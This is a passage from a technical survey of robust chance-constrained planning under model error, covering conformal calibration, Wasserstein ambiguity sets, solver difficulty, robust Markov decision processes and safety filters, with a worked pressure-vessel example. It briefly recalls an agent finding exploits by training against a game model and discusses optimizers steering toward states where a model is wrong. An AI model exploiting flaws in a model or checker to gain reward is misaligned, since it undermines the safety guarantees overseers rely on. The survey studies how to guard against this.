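| Exact two-level conformal | 24.8 m | 89.0% |
| Wasserstein, 1 m added | 24.9 m | 92.9% |
| Wasserstein, 3 m added | 26.9 m | 100% |

Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples, and it fell short in almost half of them. The exact two-level version, which uses the same calculation as the vessel's 299 readings, is designed to reach 90% coverage in 90% of calibrations. It did so in 89.0%, and sampling noise could explain the gap. Adding 1 m did about as well, but the theory gives no reason to choose 1 m in advance.

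Adding a constant was riskier on image classification, where scores lie between 0 and 1. In 6% of calibrations, a radius of 0.03 pushed the threshold above 1, so the method accepted all 1,000 possible labels.

As with the accident-free trials in the second section, the 95% confidence holds for a plan fixed in advance but not for one chosen by a search. Suppose ten plans have independent scores with the same true quantile, and 299 readings are used to set a threshold for each. If an optimizer picks the plan with the lowest threshold, that threshold will be too low about 40% of the time, instead of 5%. A designer can recalibrate the chosen plan on fresh data, but if that plan fails and the optimizer tries another, the data are no longer fresh.

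The vessel does not have this problem because every setting uses the same score, ξ, so one valid margin covers them all. When there are many uncertain quantities, each plan usually combines them differently and so needs its own threshold.

### Errors that more data does not remove

All of these methods assume that the calibration data or tasks resemble what the system will face. Guo splits the distance between the true distribution and a fitted model into two parts. The estimation error, which is the distance from the fitted model to the best one in its family, normally shrinks with more data. The approximation error, which is the distance from that best model to the true distribution, stays the same size.

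If the optimizer uses samples generated by the model, the gap between those samples and the model is a third part. Unlike approximation error, this gap closes if the designer generates enough samples. In Guo's stock-ordering tests with a 95% target, coverage was 87.5% when the model generated as many samples as there were observations, and only 94.2% with ten times as many.

The error from a change in conditions, like approximation error, does not shrink with more data from the old conditions. If the vessel's log comes from calm months, when the standard deviation is 1, and the vessel will run in a storm, when it is 1.5, the two distributions are 0.40 apart. The smallest radius that gives 95% coverage of the calm distribution is roughly 0.2 with 100 calm readings and about 0.002 with a million. More calm readings shrink the ball around the calm distribution, which is the wrong one for the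 storm, and a designer who sees the radius fall may conclude that little uncertainty remains.

Long and colleagues use separate allowances for the two errors. The first covers sampling error and shrinks with N. The second, the shift budget, covers the difference between calibration and use, and the designer has to supply it. When they calibrated the vehicle predictions on cars driving straight and tested them on turning cars, standard conformal coverage fell from 90% to 66.9%. Adding a shift budget of 8 m to a two-level conformal threshold raised coverage to 91.8%, with a circle of 31.1 m. A designer with data only on straight driving could not have worked out the 8 m.

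The radius can be set from past changes between environments. Suppose an engineer has records from 19 earlier seasons and knows, for each, the distance between the forecast distribution and the one that followed. If the coming season is exchangeable with those, the chance that its distance exceeds all 19 is at most one in twenty, so the largest past distance is a 95% radius. This method needs at least 19 seasons for a 95% radius and 99 for a 99% radius. Guo had only 12 calibration periods of historical market data, so the correct 95% radius was infinite.

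The choice of radius also depends on which changes the records include. In the vehicle data, the 90th percentile of prediction error was nearly the same in Boston and Singapore (23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other), but it rose from 20.2 m for straight driving to 29.7 m for turning. An engineer who compared only cities would have chosen a budget near zero. Powerful AI may create situations without precedent, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect, and past changes would then be of little use for predicting the next one.

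Guo's tests show how badly calibration can fail in such cases. One model used side information to predict the distribution, and its conformal radius had 94.7% measured coverage on tasks similar to its training data. When Guo deliberately misspecified the model, coverage fell to 19.4%, while a simpler method that ignored the side information had 68.9% coverage. In another simulation, a rule that adjusted the radius as new observations arrived took 123 observations to recover from an abrupt change. It covered 94.9% of the 1,500 time steps, while a fixed rule covered 59.3%. Such a rule can help when conditions drift and mistakes do little harm, but a vessel may burst well before the rule has adapted.

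The engineer can also estimate the radius by running the same plans in simulation and in reality, then measuring the distance between predicted and observed outcomes. Real trials are usually scarce, which limits how small a radius they can support. With 40 trials, the sample mean alone can be off by about 0.31 standard deviations at 95% confidence. At a 1% limit, an order-1 radius of that size adds 31 standard deviations to the margin.

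Such a test also covers only the plans it includes. In the fireball game from the first section, a comparison based on random play could have shown a close match between the model and the game. The agent found its tricks only later, by training against the model. A radius measured on ordinary plans may therefore be far too small for the plans an optimizer finds.

When there are no records or trials, the radius must be based on expert judgment. Few engineers have an opinion about Wasserstein distances, so it is better to ask them about concrete conditions and convert the answers. If an engineer says the standard deviation could reach 1.5 in a storm, that implies a radius of 0.40. If the same engineer thinks the valve could stick one time in fifty, that implies 0.24. The larger radius covers either condition alone, but if both could happen together, the designer must compute the distance for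 the combination. The conversion is exact, but there are no data to check the engineer's judgment against, and the radius is not guaranteed to cover faults the engineer did not list.

### When the limit is stricter than the data can test

When the risk level ε is very small, the log may contain no readings from the worst ε fraction of cases, which is the part of the distribution that matters. The chance that N readings all miss this part is (1 − ε)^N, or about 37% when N = 1/ε. The designer needs about 3/ε readings to reduce that chance to 5%.

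Long and colleagues give the smallest calibration sample sizes at which conformal methods return a finite threshold at 95% confidence. The exact method needs about 3/ε readings. A simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality needs far more, because its correction does not shrink with ε. The last column gives the minimum number of readings from the vessel's true distribution that could reduce the θ/ε part of the Wasserstein margin to 1.

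| Risk level | Exact conformal | Hoeffding formula | Order-1 Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 639 | about 3,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 15,178 | about 86,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,499,866 | about 8.6 million |

Below these sample sizes, the conformal methods return an infinite threshold. A Wasserstein ball always returns a finite one because of the assumption behind its radius. Long and colleagues count this as an advantage for small samples. In their example with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, however, a single reading gives a valid 95% radius of 1.36, so the threshold is always above the largest possible value. A smaller, tuned radius would look more useful but would have no guarantee.

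The vessel has the same problem at a limit of one in a million. With 1,000 readings, only a thousandth of the largest reading's weight enters the sum-of-distances condition. The margin is that reading plus θ/ε, which is at least 93,000 for a radius with 95% coverage. The true distribution requires a margin of 7.1, but 1,000 readings are too few to establish this. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 readings would be a hundred times more frequent than the limit allows, but the log would have a 90% chance of not containing it.

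A claim at this level has to rest on something besides the log, such as a pressure the pump cannot physically exceed. Engineers also calculate small probabilities from larger ones they can test. If two shut-off valves each fail one time in a thousand, and do so independently, both fail together one time in a million. About 3,000 failure-free tests of each valve would support the individual rates, but confirming independence by watching for joint failures would take about three million tests.

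## Can the constraint be solved at realistic size?

Checking whether a given plan meets a robust chance constraint usually takes little computing time, but finding the best plan that meets it can take an impractical amount.

For a Wasserstein ball, the check follows from the sum-of-distances theorem. The verifier computes each reading's distance to the harmful region, adds the smallest εN distances and compares the total with θN. With one linear safety condition, a million readings and 100 uncertain quantities, this takes about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second.

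A certificate of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe requires only checking that a given plan satisfies the constraint. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the bound on the probability of harm holds for every plan that passes this check, so a designer can let an untrusted AI system search for plans and test only the one it proposes.

The check depends on accurate distances. If a neural network or a simulator determines which outcomes are harmful, finding the nearest harmful outcome is itself a hard search problem. If the search misses that outcome, the check overestimates the distance and may approve an unsafe plan. Using a proven lower bound on the distance avoids this error but rejects some safe plans.

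### Why the search is hard

The vessel's setting is easy to optimize because the readings rank in the same order of danger at every setting. If the plan has to leave one reading in the harmful region, it is always the highest one. With several uncertain quantities, the most dangerous readings differ between plans, so the optimizer also has to choose which readings to leave in the harmful region. An ordinary 10% limit on 100 readings lets a plan cause harm in up to ten of them, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten.

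The problem is hard even without robustness. Chen and colleagues note that, with no ambiguity set, it is NP-hard when the readings come from a log and every condition is linear, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Xie cites a proof that the problem with a Wasserstein ball is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small. These results concern the worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier.

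A moment set avoids this problem if there is only one linear condition. The constraint then depends only on the mean and the covariance matrix. If the set fixes both, it is a second-order cone constraint, a convex type that standard solvers handle reliably. More readings improve the estimates without making the optimization problem larger.

Requiring several conditions to hold together usually destroys this convexity, because the worst-case distribution can divide its harmful probability among them in different ways. Xie lists an exception for an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity when the mean and covariance are known. Another exception covers any number of linear conditions if the uncertainty affects only their limits and the set fixes the mean and a suitable measure of spread. Outside such cases, planners mostly use cautious approximations.

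### The exact formulation

For a Wasserstein ball, Chen and colleagues and Xie independently turned the constraint into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a plan x is safe for a reading ξᵢ when a(x)ᵀξᵢ < b(x). Chen and colleagues' version has three groups of constraints:

εN·t − (s₁ + … + s_N) ≥ θN·‖a(x)‖

b(x) − a(x)ᵀξᵢ + M·qᵢ ≥ t − sᵢ, for every reading i

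M·(1 − qᵢ) ≥ t − sᵢ, for every reading i

Here ‖a(x)‖ is the dual norm, each sᵢ is at least 0, each qᵢ is either 0 or 1, and M is a large constant.

In the first constraint, t is a cut-off distance and sᵢ is the amount by which reading i's distance falls short of it. With the best choice of t, the left-hand side equals the sum of the εN smallest distances, so the distances don't need to be sorted.

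The variable qᵢ is 1 if the plan gives up on reading i and 0 if it doesn't. When qᵢ is 0, the second constraint counts the reading's actual slack. When qᵢ is 1, the large M switches that constraint off, and the third constraint counts the reading's distance as zero.

For example, with the ten-reading log from the Wasserstein section, a risk level of 20% and a radius of 0.02, the two smallest distances must add up to at least 0.2. At a setting of 8.4, harm starts at a fluctuation of 1.6. The reading of 2.1 is already in the harmful region, so its q is 1 and its distance is 0. The next-largest reading, 1.4, is 0.2 from harm. With t = 0.2, the distance for 2.1 is 0.2 below t and no other distance is below t, so the left-hand side is 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, which just meets the constraint.

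Making a chance constraint robust adds no yes-or-no variables, which are what make the problem hard. The ordinary constraint already needs N of them for N readings. The robust version adds N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints. With 1,000 readings and ten decision variables, the number of continuous variables rises from 10 to 1,011 and the number of constraints from 1,001 to 2,001.

The constant M causes much of the trouble in practice. Solvers first let each qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the achievable payoff. They then split the problem into cases until the limit matches the payoff of the best plan found. But if every qᵢ is ½, both constraints on a reading gain M/2 of slack, and every safe reading counts as M/2 from harm in the easy problem. With a large M, the robust constraint then has almost no effect, and the upper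 limit is of little use to the solver.

Setting M too small only rules out some valid plans, but setting it too large can admit an unsafe one through rounding. Solvers treat a value as a whole number if it is close enough to one, often within 0.00001. If M is 100,000, a qᵢ of 0.00001 counts as 0 but adds a full unit of false slack. The designer can catch this error by computing the distances for the final plan directly.

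Adding the ordinary chance constraint improves the formulation. The nominal distribution belongs to the ball, so at most εN readings can be in the harmful region. The qᵢ can therefore sum to at most εN, and the solver can no longer set them all to ½. Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan, Küçükyavuz and Lee developed stronger formulations in two papers. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Right-Hand Side Uncertainty under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) covers uncertainty in the limits b, and *Strong Formulations for Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Left-Hand Side Uncertainty* (2020) extends the approach to uncertainty in the coefficients that multiply the decision.

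In *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) say this work improved scaling, but conclude that exact formulations still quickly come to require too much computation as problems grow.

### How long exact solutions take

In 2018 experiments, Chen and colleagues planned shipments from five factories to between 10 and 50 distribution centers with uncertain demand. The plan had to have at least a 90% probability of meeting demand at every center at once. They tried ten evenly spaced radii, from 0.001 up to the point where no plan was possible. The table gives the median solution time on one processor core. Where the median exceeded an hour, it gives the optimality gap, which is how far the plan found could still be from the best one.

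| Readings | Centers | Ordinary constraint | Smallest radius | Second-smallest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 16 s | 167 s | 0.3 s |
| 100 | 10 | 16 s | 166 s | 4.7 s |
| 100 | 50 | 1,293 s | 0.8% gap | 20 s |
| 150 | 10 | 95 s | 0.7% gap | 86 s |
| 150 | 50 | 0.4% gap | 3.0% gap | 325 s |

The robust problem was harder to solve than the ordinary one only at the smallest radius. A larger radius leaves fewer combinations of readings on which a plan is allowed to fail, so the set of permitted plans becomes closer to convex. The number of readings affected solution time more than the number of centers did. With ten centers and the second-smallest radius, increasing the readings from 50 to 150 raised the time from 0.1 to 86 seconds.

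Xie tested a problem in which a planner chooses how much of each of 20 items to take, subject to ten capacity limits and with uncertain item weights. With 100 readings, the solver found the best plan within two minutes in every case. With 1,000 readings, it finished none of the 40 cases within an hour, and the average gap was between 26% and 28%, much larger than in the shipping problem, partly because there were more readings. The uncertain weights also multiply the amounts chosen, whereas the uncertain demand in the shipping problem affects only the limits.

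For problems where the planner takes all or none of each item, Xie derived a formulation without M. It uses the constraints' submodularity (diminishing returns) to generate linear inequalities in place of M. On 40 cases with 20 items and 1,000 readings, the formulation with M solved 11 within an hour and found no permitted plan in eight. The version without M solved all 40, usually within ten minutes and always within 31. However, 20 yes-or-no choices allow only about a million plans, so a computer could check every one with the distance formula.

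If the solver stops with an optimality gap, any plan it returns still meets the robust constraint, apart from rounding errors. The gap only limits how much better another plan could perform. Chen and colleagues suspected from the solver's logs that it found near-optimal shipping plans early and spent most of its time proving they were near-optimal. A designer can therefore stop the solver early, once it has found a permitted plan.

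These measurements date from 2018 to 2020, and newer solvers and computers would be faster, but recent extensions are more demanding. Bomze and colleagues (2026) apply the exact formulation to a loss that is quadratic in the decision, a problem that can be NP-hard even without uncertainty. Measuring error by its largest entry keeps their formulation manageable, but the problem takes more computing when the matrix is indefinite, meaning the quadratic form can be positive or negative. The mixture-based method of Dey and Mehrotra, described earlier, took up to 24 hours.

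### The CVaR approximation

Most of the difficulty comes from one feature of the distances, which is that they cannot fall below zero. A reading 5 units inside the harmful region counts the same as one exactly on its edge. Xie's equivalent condition makes this explicit. It limits the CVaR of the negative distance, requiring

θ/ε + CVaR(−distance) ≤ 0,

so that the nearest ε fraction of readings are on average at least θ/ε from harm. The CVaR approximation replaces each distance with a signed one, which is negative for readings inside the harmful region. The yes-or-no variables and M then disappear, leaving a convex problem.

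The approximation is cautious because a signed distance is never larger than the actual distance. The signed distance is negative for readings that are already harmful. Chen and colleagues interpret these negative distances as fictitious savings, as if the adversary regained some of its transport budget.

In the ten-reading example, the exact constraint permits a setting of 8.4, while the CVaR version permits only 8.15. At 8.15, harm starts at 1.85, so the two signed distances are −0.25 and 0.45, which add up to the required 0.2. The difference becomes much larger if the log contains an extreme value. If a stuck valve had made the highest reading 12 rather than 2.1, the exact constraint would still allow that reading to fall in the harmful region and permit 8.4. The CVaR version would permit only 3.2, because the other reading's distance must offset how far the extreme one is inside the harmful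 region. This extra caution may be welcome if a larger excess of pressure does more damage, but the chance constraint does not require it.

Chen and colleagues study approximations that multiply each reading's signed distance by a weight between 0 and 1. They prove that any convex set of plans that meet the robust constraint fits inside the set given by some choice of weights, and that the best choice recovers the exact optimum. Finding that choice is NP-hard. If all the weights must be equal, the best value is 1, so CVaR is the best approximation with equal weights. In the stuck-valve example, giving the extreme reading a weight of 0 restores the setting of 8.4, so a designer who can guess which readings to ignore can improve on CVaR without solving the full problem. The guess may lead to a plan that performs worse, but the plan will still satisfy the robust bound.

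The approximation is exact in two cases. The first is when the best plan keeps every reading safe, because then no signed distance is negative. In the original ten-reading example, this happens at any radius of 0.07 or more. The second is when ε is at most 1/N, because even one harmful reading would then use up the whole risk limit, so a permitted plan has to keep every reading safe.

Both cases matter for safety. A radius large enough to cover a serious model error often leads to the first. For the vessel, an order-1 ball of radius 0.40 requires a margin of 42.6, far beyond any likely reading. A limit of one in a million with 1,000 readings easily satisfies the second condition. Most of the hard search problems have loose limits and small radii. Strict limits or large radii make the computation easier, but may leave no useful plan.

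In Xie's tests, the approximation was fast and sacrificed little payoff. With 100 readings, each case took less than a second, and at a 10% risk level the plans were on average about 2% worse than the best ones. With 1,000 readings, each case took less than two seconds, and the plans were on average within 0.5% of those the exact method had found after an hour, and often better. Xie also solved an outer approximation, which permits slightly more than the constraint does and so gives an upper limit on the best payoff. In the first case with 1,000 readings, combining the two approximations cut the gap between this limit and the payoff of the best plan found from 25% to 9%, although the outer one also ran for the full hour.

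The sample sizes in the previous section make this speed important. With a 1% limit, reducing the θ/ε part of the vessel's margin to 1 took about 86,000 readings. An exact formulation would need 86,000 yes-or-no variables, while the largest tests above had 1,000. The CVaR version needs no such variables, and it raises the required margin only from about 4.98 to 5.00 if the readings follow the vessel's true distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1.5.

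### Splitting the risk among conditions

When a plan has to meet several conditions at once, the Bonferroni inequality gives another approximation. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so a planner can divide ε among the conditions and constrain each one separately. If the uncertainty affects only the limits, each constraint becomes a fixed margin that the planner can compute in advance. With linear costs, the whole problem is then a linear program, which solvers can handle at very large sizes.

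For ten independent vessels with a joint limit of 1%, an equal split gives each a limit of 0.1%. Under the normal model this is nearly exact, because the joint limit also works out to about 0.1% per vessel. With a Wasserstein ball, the split can be far more conservative than the joint constraint. For a ball of order-1 radius 0.40 around ten independent standard normal distributions, with all the vessels at the same setting, the exact joint constraint requires a margin of about 43, while the split requires 402. The split requires more because it lets the adversary use the whole transport budget on every vessel, although there is only one budget for all ten.

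Chen and colleagues construct examples in which either method finds no plan although good plans exist. The examples apply when data are plentiful and the radius shrinks towards zero. The following numbers fit those conditions, with a joint limit of 1%.

In one example, two decisions, each between 0.8 and 1, must both exceed the same uncertain quantity, which is 1 with probability 0.7% and otherwise 0. Both conditions fail together, so a plan's total risk can be 0.7%, within the 1% limit. The Bonferroni method has to split the 1% between two conditions that each fail 0.7% of the time, so at least one gets too small a share. CVaR works here because, in the worst 1% of cases, a decision of 0.8 falls short by 0.2 in seven tenths of them and has 0.8 to spare in the rest, so its average margin is positive.

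In the other example, only one condition is ever at risk, and its decision must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The Bonferroni method can give this condition almost the whole risk limit and find the best plan. CVaR rejects every plan, because the shortfall is now at least 0.4 in seven tenths of the worst cases, and the 0.6 margin in the others is too small to offset it. CVaR therefore does badly when rare failures are severe, and Bonferroni does badly when failures coincide. For moment sets with a known mean and covariance, CVaR does at least as well as Bonferroni if the planner scales the conditions suitably, but finding the best scaling is a non-convex problem.

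ALSO-X, mentioned earlier for infinite-order balls, uses the easily computed check directly. The planner sets an upper limit on the objective it is minimizing and, within that limit, finds the plan with the smallest worst-case expected violation, which is a convex problem. It then checks the plan against the exact constraint, lowering the limit if the plan passes and raising it if the plan fails. Chen and colleagues give one example where ALSO-X finds the best plan and both other methods find none, and another where the reverse happens. In the second example, the plan with the smallest expected violation puts every outcome exactly on the edge of the harmful region, so its expected violation in the data is zero even though every outcome counts as harm.

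Approximations can also be worse and slower than the exact method. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier approximation by Xie and Shabbir Ahmed on portfolios of 50 assets with 100 readings. Its portfolios typically cost 1.1 to 2.9 times as much as the exact ones, and it took about 5 to 11 times as long, although it was faster on larger samples. The comparison put the approximation at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues held it to the original risk limit, where it has no performance guarantee.

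No approximation is always best, so a planner can run several, check each resulting plan with the distance formula, and keep the best plan that passes.

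## What changes when the model is used to plan over many steps?

So far the vessel's controller has chosen one setting and faced one fluctuation, but most systems act repeatedly. A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so an early error affects every later prediction.

Suppose that, in every state, the probability the model gives to any next-step event is within δ of the true probability. It is then possible to simulate the model and the real system side by side so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. They agree for n steps in a row with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. If a verifier has proved that a plan never causes harm in the model, the plan is harmless in reality with at least that probability:

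| Error per step (δ) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Keeping (1 − δ)^n at 99% over n = 1,000 steps requires a δ of about one in 100,000. If the plan's probability of harm under the model is p, its true probability of harm is at most p + 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

Suppose the vessel runs for 24 hours with a new, independent fluctuation each hour, and the permitted probability of a burst is 1% for the whole day. Each hour can then have a burst probability of only 0.042%, which requires a margin of 3.34 under the nominal distribution. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, the hourly probability with that margin is 1.3%, and the vessel bursts on 27% of days.

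The general formula is far more pessimistic. The nominal and true distributions are 0.19 apart in total variation. With δ set to that distance and p at 1%, the formula's upper limit on the daily probability of a burst is slightly above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, while the true figure is 27%. The formula counts every disagreement between the distributions as a possible burst, although most disagreements here are between two harmless pressures. It also requires δ to bound the model's error in every state that the plan can reach. An average error measured on a log is not enough, because a planner can steer toward states where the model is much worse than average.

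A model that is always slightly wrong about a position has a δ of 1, which makes the formula useless. For such models, we can instead track the distance between the predicted and true positions. If each step adds an error of at most e and the system multiplies existing errors by at most L, the error after n steps is at most e(1 + L + … + L^(n−1)). With e = 0.01 and 50 steps, this bound is 0.5 when L is 1 and 11.6 when L is 1.1. When L is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however many steps there are. A controller that corrects deviations as they appear can lower L, so feedback matters as much as the model's accuracy.

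### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The robust version replaces each of these distributions with an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a). Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a world model allows for such sets.

Let H_k(s) be the lowest worst-case probability of harm that the controller can achieve over the next k steps from state s. It is 1 in harmful states, and H_0 is 0 everywhere else. Otherwise,

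H_k(s) = min over actions a of max { Σ P(s′) H_(k−1)(s′) : P ∈ 𝒫(s, a) },

where the sum covers the possible next states s′. This calculation, the worst-case backup, starts at the final step and works backwards. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the theory behind it in 2005.

Suppose the vessel can be normal, stressed or burst. In the nominal model, a normal vessel becomes stressed with probability 5% each hour. A stressed vessel bursts with probability 10% and otherwise returns to normal. The engineer thinks each probability could be up to twice as high. With one hour left, a normal vessel cannot burst, and the worst-case probability that a stressed one bursts is 20%. With two hours left, the worst case for a normal vessel is 10% × 20%, or 2%. With three hours left, it is 10% × 20% + 90% × 2%, or 3.8%. The nominal model gives 0.98% over the same three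 hours, which would meet a 1% limit. Doubling each probability roughly quadruples the risk because the vessel must become stressed and then burst.

Venting a stressed vessel loses that hour's output but cuts the chance of a burst to at most 1%. If the controller can do this, the worst-case chance of a burst over three hours falls to 0.19%. The frequency of stress is as uncertain as before, but the controller now has a good way to respond when stress occurs.

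The backup works because the sets are rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses a distribution separately for each state and action. Without this property, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. But the separate choices can combine into a model that the engineer knows is impossible. Suppose the vessel alternates between two pumps, and exactly one of them has a fault that bursts the vessel with probability 0.1% in each hour of use. Over a day, each pump runs for 12 hours, so the risk is 1.2% whichever pump is faulty. A rectangular set cannot include the constraint that only one pump is faulty, so the adversary makes both faulty and the worst case becomes 2.4%. A planner with a 2% limit would then reject the plan, even though its risk is only 1.2%.

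Rectangularity adds no unnecessary conservatism if conditions can change from step to step in any combination, as gusts of wind might. It adds the most when one fixed but unknown fact explains the model's errors everywhere. Coverage is also harder to guarantee, because every set has to contain its true distribution. With 1,000 state-action pairs and an overall failure probability of 5%, the simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the sets, which leaves each a failure probability of 0.005%.

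### Adding a limit on harm

Usually the aim is to maximize output while keeping the probability of harm below ε. The planner then has two worst cases to consider, because the distribution that reduces output most may not be the one that makes harm most likely.

The best action in a state can also depend on how likely the plan was to reach that state. Suppose a normal vessel has two hours left and a 1% limit on the chance of a burst. The plan can allow a 10% chance of a burst in the stressed state, because it reaches that state at most 10% of the time. If the vessel becomes stressed, a controller that applies the 1% limit afresh will reject the plan it was following. The controller must therefore track how much risk the plan still allows.

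Many methods combine the two goals by subtracting a weighted measure of harm from the reward. Toshinori Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in the robust setting, gradient-based training on this combined score can get stuck at a poor policy when the two goals conflict. They instead follow the gradient of one goal at a time, and proved that this method finds a near-optimal policy.

The definition of harm also matters. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that constrained decision processes usually limit the expected total cost of a run. Their method instead limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe state.

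### Robust predictive control

Model predictive control plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the state it actually reached. Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, build a Wasserstein ball around recently observed disturbances. Their controller must keep the system within its limits over the whole planning horizon, with a set probability, under every distribution in the ball. They use the CVaR approximation from the previous section to turn each planning problem into a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well.

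The method assumes a known linear system with independent disturbances from a known bounded region. It treats only the distribution of the disturbances as uncertain, so the ball does not protect against errors in the system's equations.

Earlier "tube-based" controllers fix in advance how strongly they will correct deviations from the plan. Chen and Doerschel optimize the corrections together with the plan by making each future action a linear function of the disturbances the controller will have seen by then. They prove that the set of starting states with a permitted plan is at least as large as under the tube-based method. In simulations, their controller also had better average performance and kept the state less variable.

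With replanning, as with the stressed vessel, a plan that is acceptable now can lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. To prevent this, Chen and Doerschel add constraints for every possible sequence of disturbances over the first steps of the plan. After any such sequence, the remaining plan must still meet its limits with the required probability, and the final state must lie in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. These requirements rely on the disturbances staying within the bounded region, not on the ball. If the disturbances were normally distributed, and therefore unbounded, such a guarantee would generally be impossible. The extra constraints and variables also make each planning problem considerably larger.

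### A safety filter with a backup policy

A safety filter lets another controller run the system and takes over only when it has to. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that works with nonlinear systems and disturbances of almost any form. It switches between a task policy, which performs well but may be unsafe, and a backup policy, such as slowing down and circling. The filter searches only for how long the task policy may run before the backup takes over, which is a single number instead of a whole plan.

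The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Once the system is in a known safe region, the backup policy must keep it there forever, except with a small probability α. The true distribution of the disturbances must lie in an infinite-order Wasserstein ball of known radius θ around the nominal one. And the safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, must change by at most a known amount L for each unit of change in the disturbances.

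At each step, for each of a range of switching times, the filter draws disturbance sequences from the nominal distribution and simulates the task policy followed by the backup. A simulated run counts as a failure if its margin at any point is L × θ or less, or if it does not end far enough inside the backup's safe region. No distribution in the ball moves a disturbance sequence by more than θ, so the count includes every simulated run that such a move could make harmful. The filter then computes an upper confidence limit on the failure probability for each switching time and picks the latest time whose limit is within the allowed probability. If there is none, it keeps the previous switching time.

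In one set of tests, a simulated car had to drive past two obstacles. The filter compared 50 switching times, using 1,000 simulated runs for each, at 99% confidence. With a 5% risk limit, half of it reserved for the backup policy, the filter allowed at most nine failures in the 1,000 runs for each switching time.

Each accepted plan is then safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, at the stated confidence. But the guarantee covers one plan, and the filter makes a new one 20 times a second. Over 25 starting positions, whole runs were much less safe than the limit might suggest:

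| Risk limit for each plan | Safe runs | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | never reached |
| 5% | 88% | 7.49 s |
| 10% | 80% | 7.37 s |
| 50% | 12% | 6.50 s |

A run that reaches the goal in 7.5 seconds contains about 150 plans, each with its own 5% allowance. Cherenson and colleagues note that dividing the risk limit and the permitted error rate among the plans would give a guarantee for the whole run, but would make the planning more conservative. If both were divided equally, each switching time would need about 80,000 simulated runs without a failure, and the backup policy would have to be correspondingly reliable.

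At a 1% limit, the car never reached the goal because the filter used the backup policy throughout. Certifying that limit takes at least about 1,700 simulated runs, even if none of them fails, and the filter had only 1,000.

With only 25 starting positions, small differences in these rates mean little. In a second batch with the same 5% limit and radius, 92% of runs were safe instead of 88%. Increasing the radius 50-fold raised the share of safe runs to 96% and lengthened the trip from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds. The test was also easier than the worst case the guarantee allows for, because the model error came from shifting the disturbances in random directions.

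In a comparison with a 10% limit, the filter kept 96% of runs safe. The older filter it extends, which ignores random disturbances, kept 16% safe. A Wasserstein-based predictive controller that had to use a linear model kept 28% safe, counting runs where it found no plan as unsafe. The new filter took about 0.02 seconds per decision, while the predictive controller took more than 7 seconds.

The filter also raised the share of safe half-laps by a simulated racing car from 76% to 92%, while slowing the car by less than 2%. For a simulated fighter jet flying through a canyon, the share of safe flights rose from 40% to 88%. In both cases, the researchers designed the backup policy by hand and did not verify it, so the formal guarantee does not apply.

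### Learned models and the older pessimistic methods

The methods described so far start from equations or a simulator written by hand. When a neural network learns the dynamics from data instead, its errors are harder to describe, and there are more of them for an optimizer to find.

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, train a policy in a model learned from a fixed data set. MOPO subtracts an estimate of the model's error from the reward. MOReL trains several models and ends an imagined run with a large penalty when the run enters a region where they disagree. Later methods replaced the fixed penalty with an adversary. RAMBO (2022), for example, trains the model to make the current policy perform badly while still fitting the data. The reward cuts in *HaWMPO* and *Dream-MPC*, described in the first section, are closer to the original penalties.

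Such penalties reduce the gain from exploitation, but they do not limit the probability of harm, because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

### Conformal error bounds on trajectories

Several methods from 2026 aim to limit the probability of harm, and most of them use conformal error bounds instead of ambiguity sets. The conformal methods compare predicted and real trajectories to find a distance that the prediction error exceeds with probability at most α. The planner then keeps the tube of all points within that distance of the predicted path outside the harmful region. This is equivalent to guarding against every distribution under which the real trajectory stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − α. In the worst case, the trajectory leaves the tube with probability α and causes harm whenever it does, so the bound on the probability of harm is α.

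In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) measure the largest gap between the predicted and true paths over the whole trajectory for each of 100 calibration problems. They then enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by a high quantile of these gaps.

One test vehicle moves up to 20% more slowly than the model predicts. Its heading is correct, so at the full 20% slowdown it always covers 20% less straight-line distance than planned. By the time it should reach the goal, it is at least 2 units from its predicted position, on a course where the obstacles have radii between 1 and 3. With a simulated quadrotor and a learned model, plans made without the correction completed about 55% of tasks. Corrected plans with a 90% target completed all of them, but the planner found a plan less often as the target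 rose.

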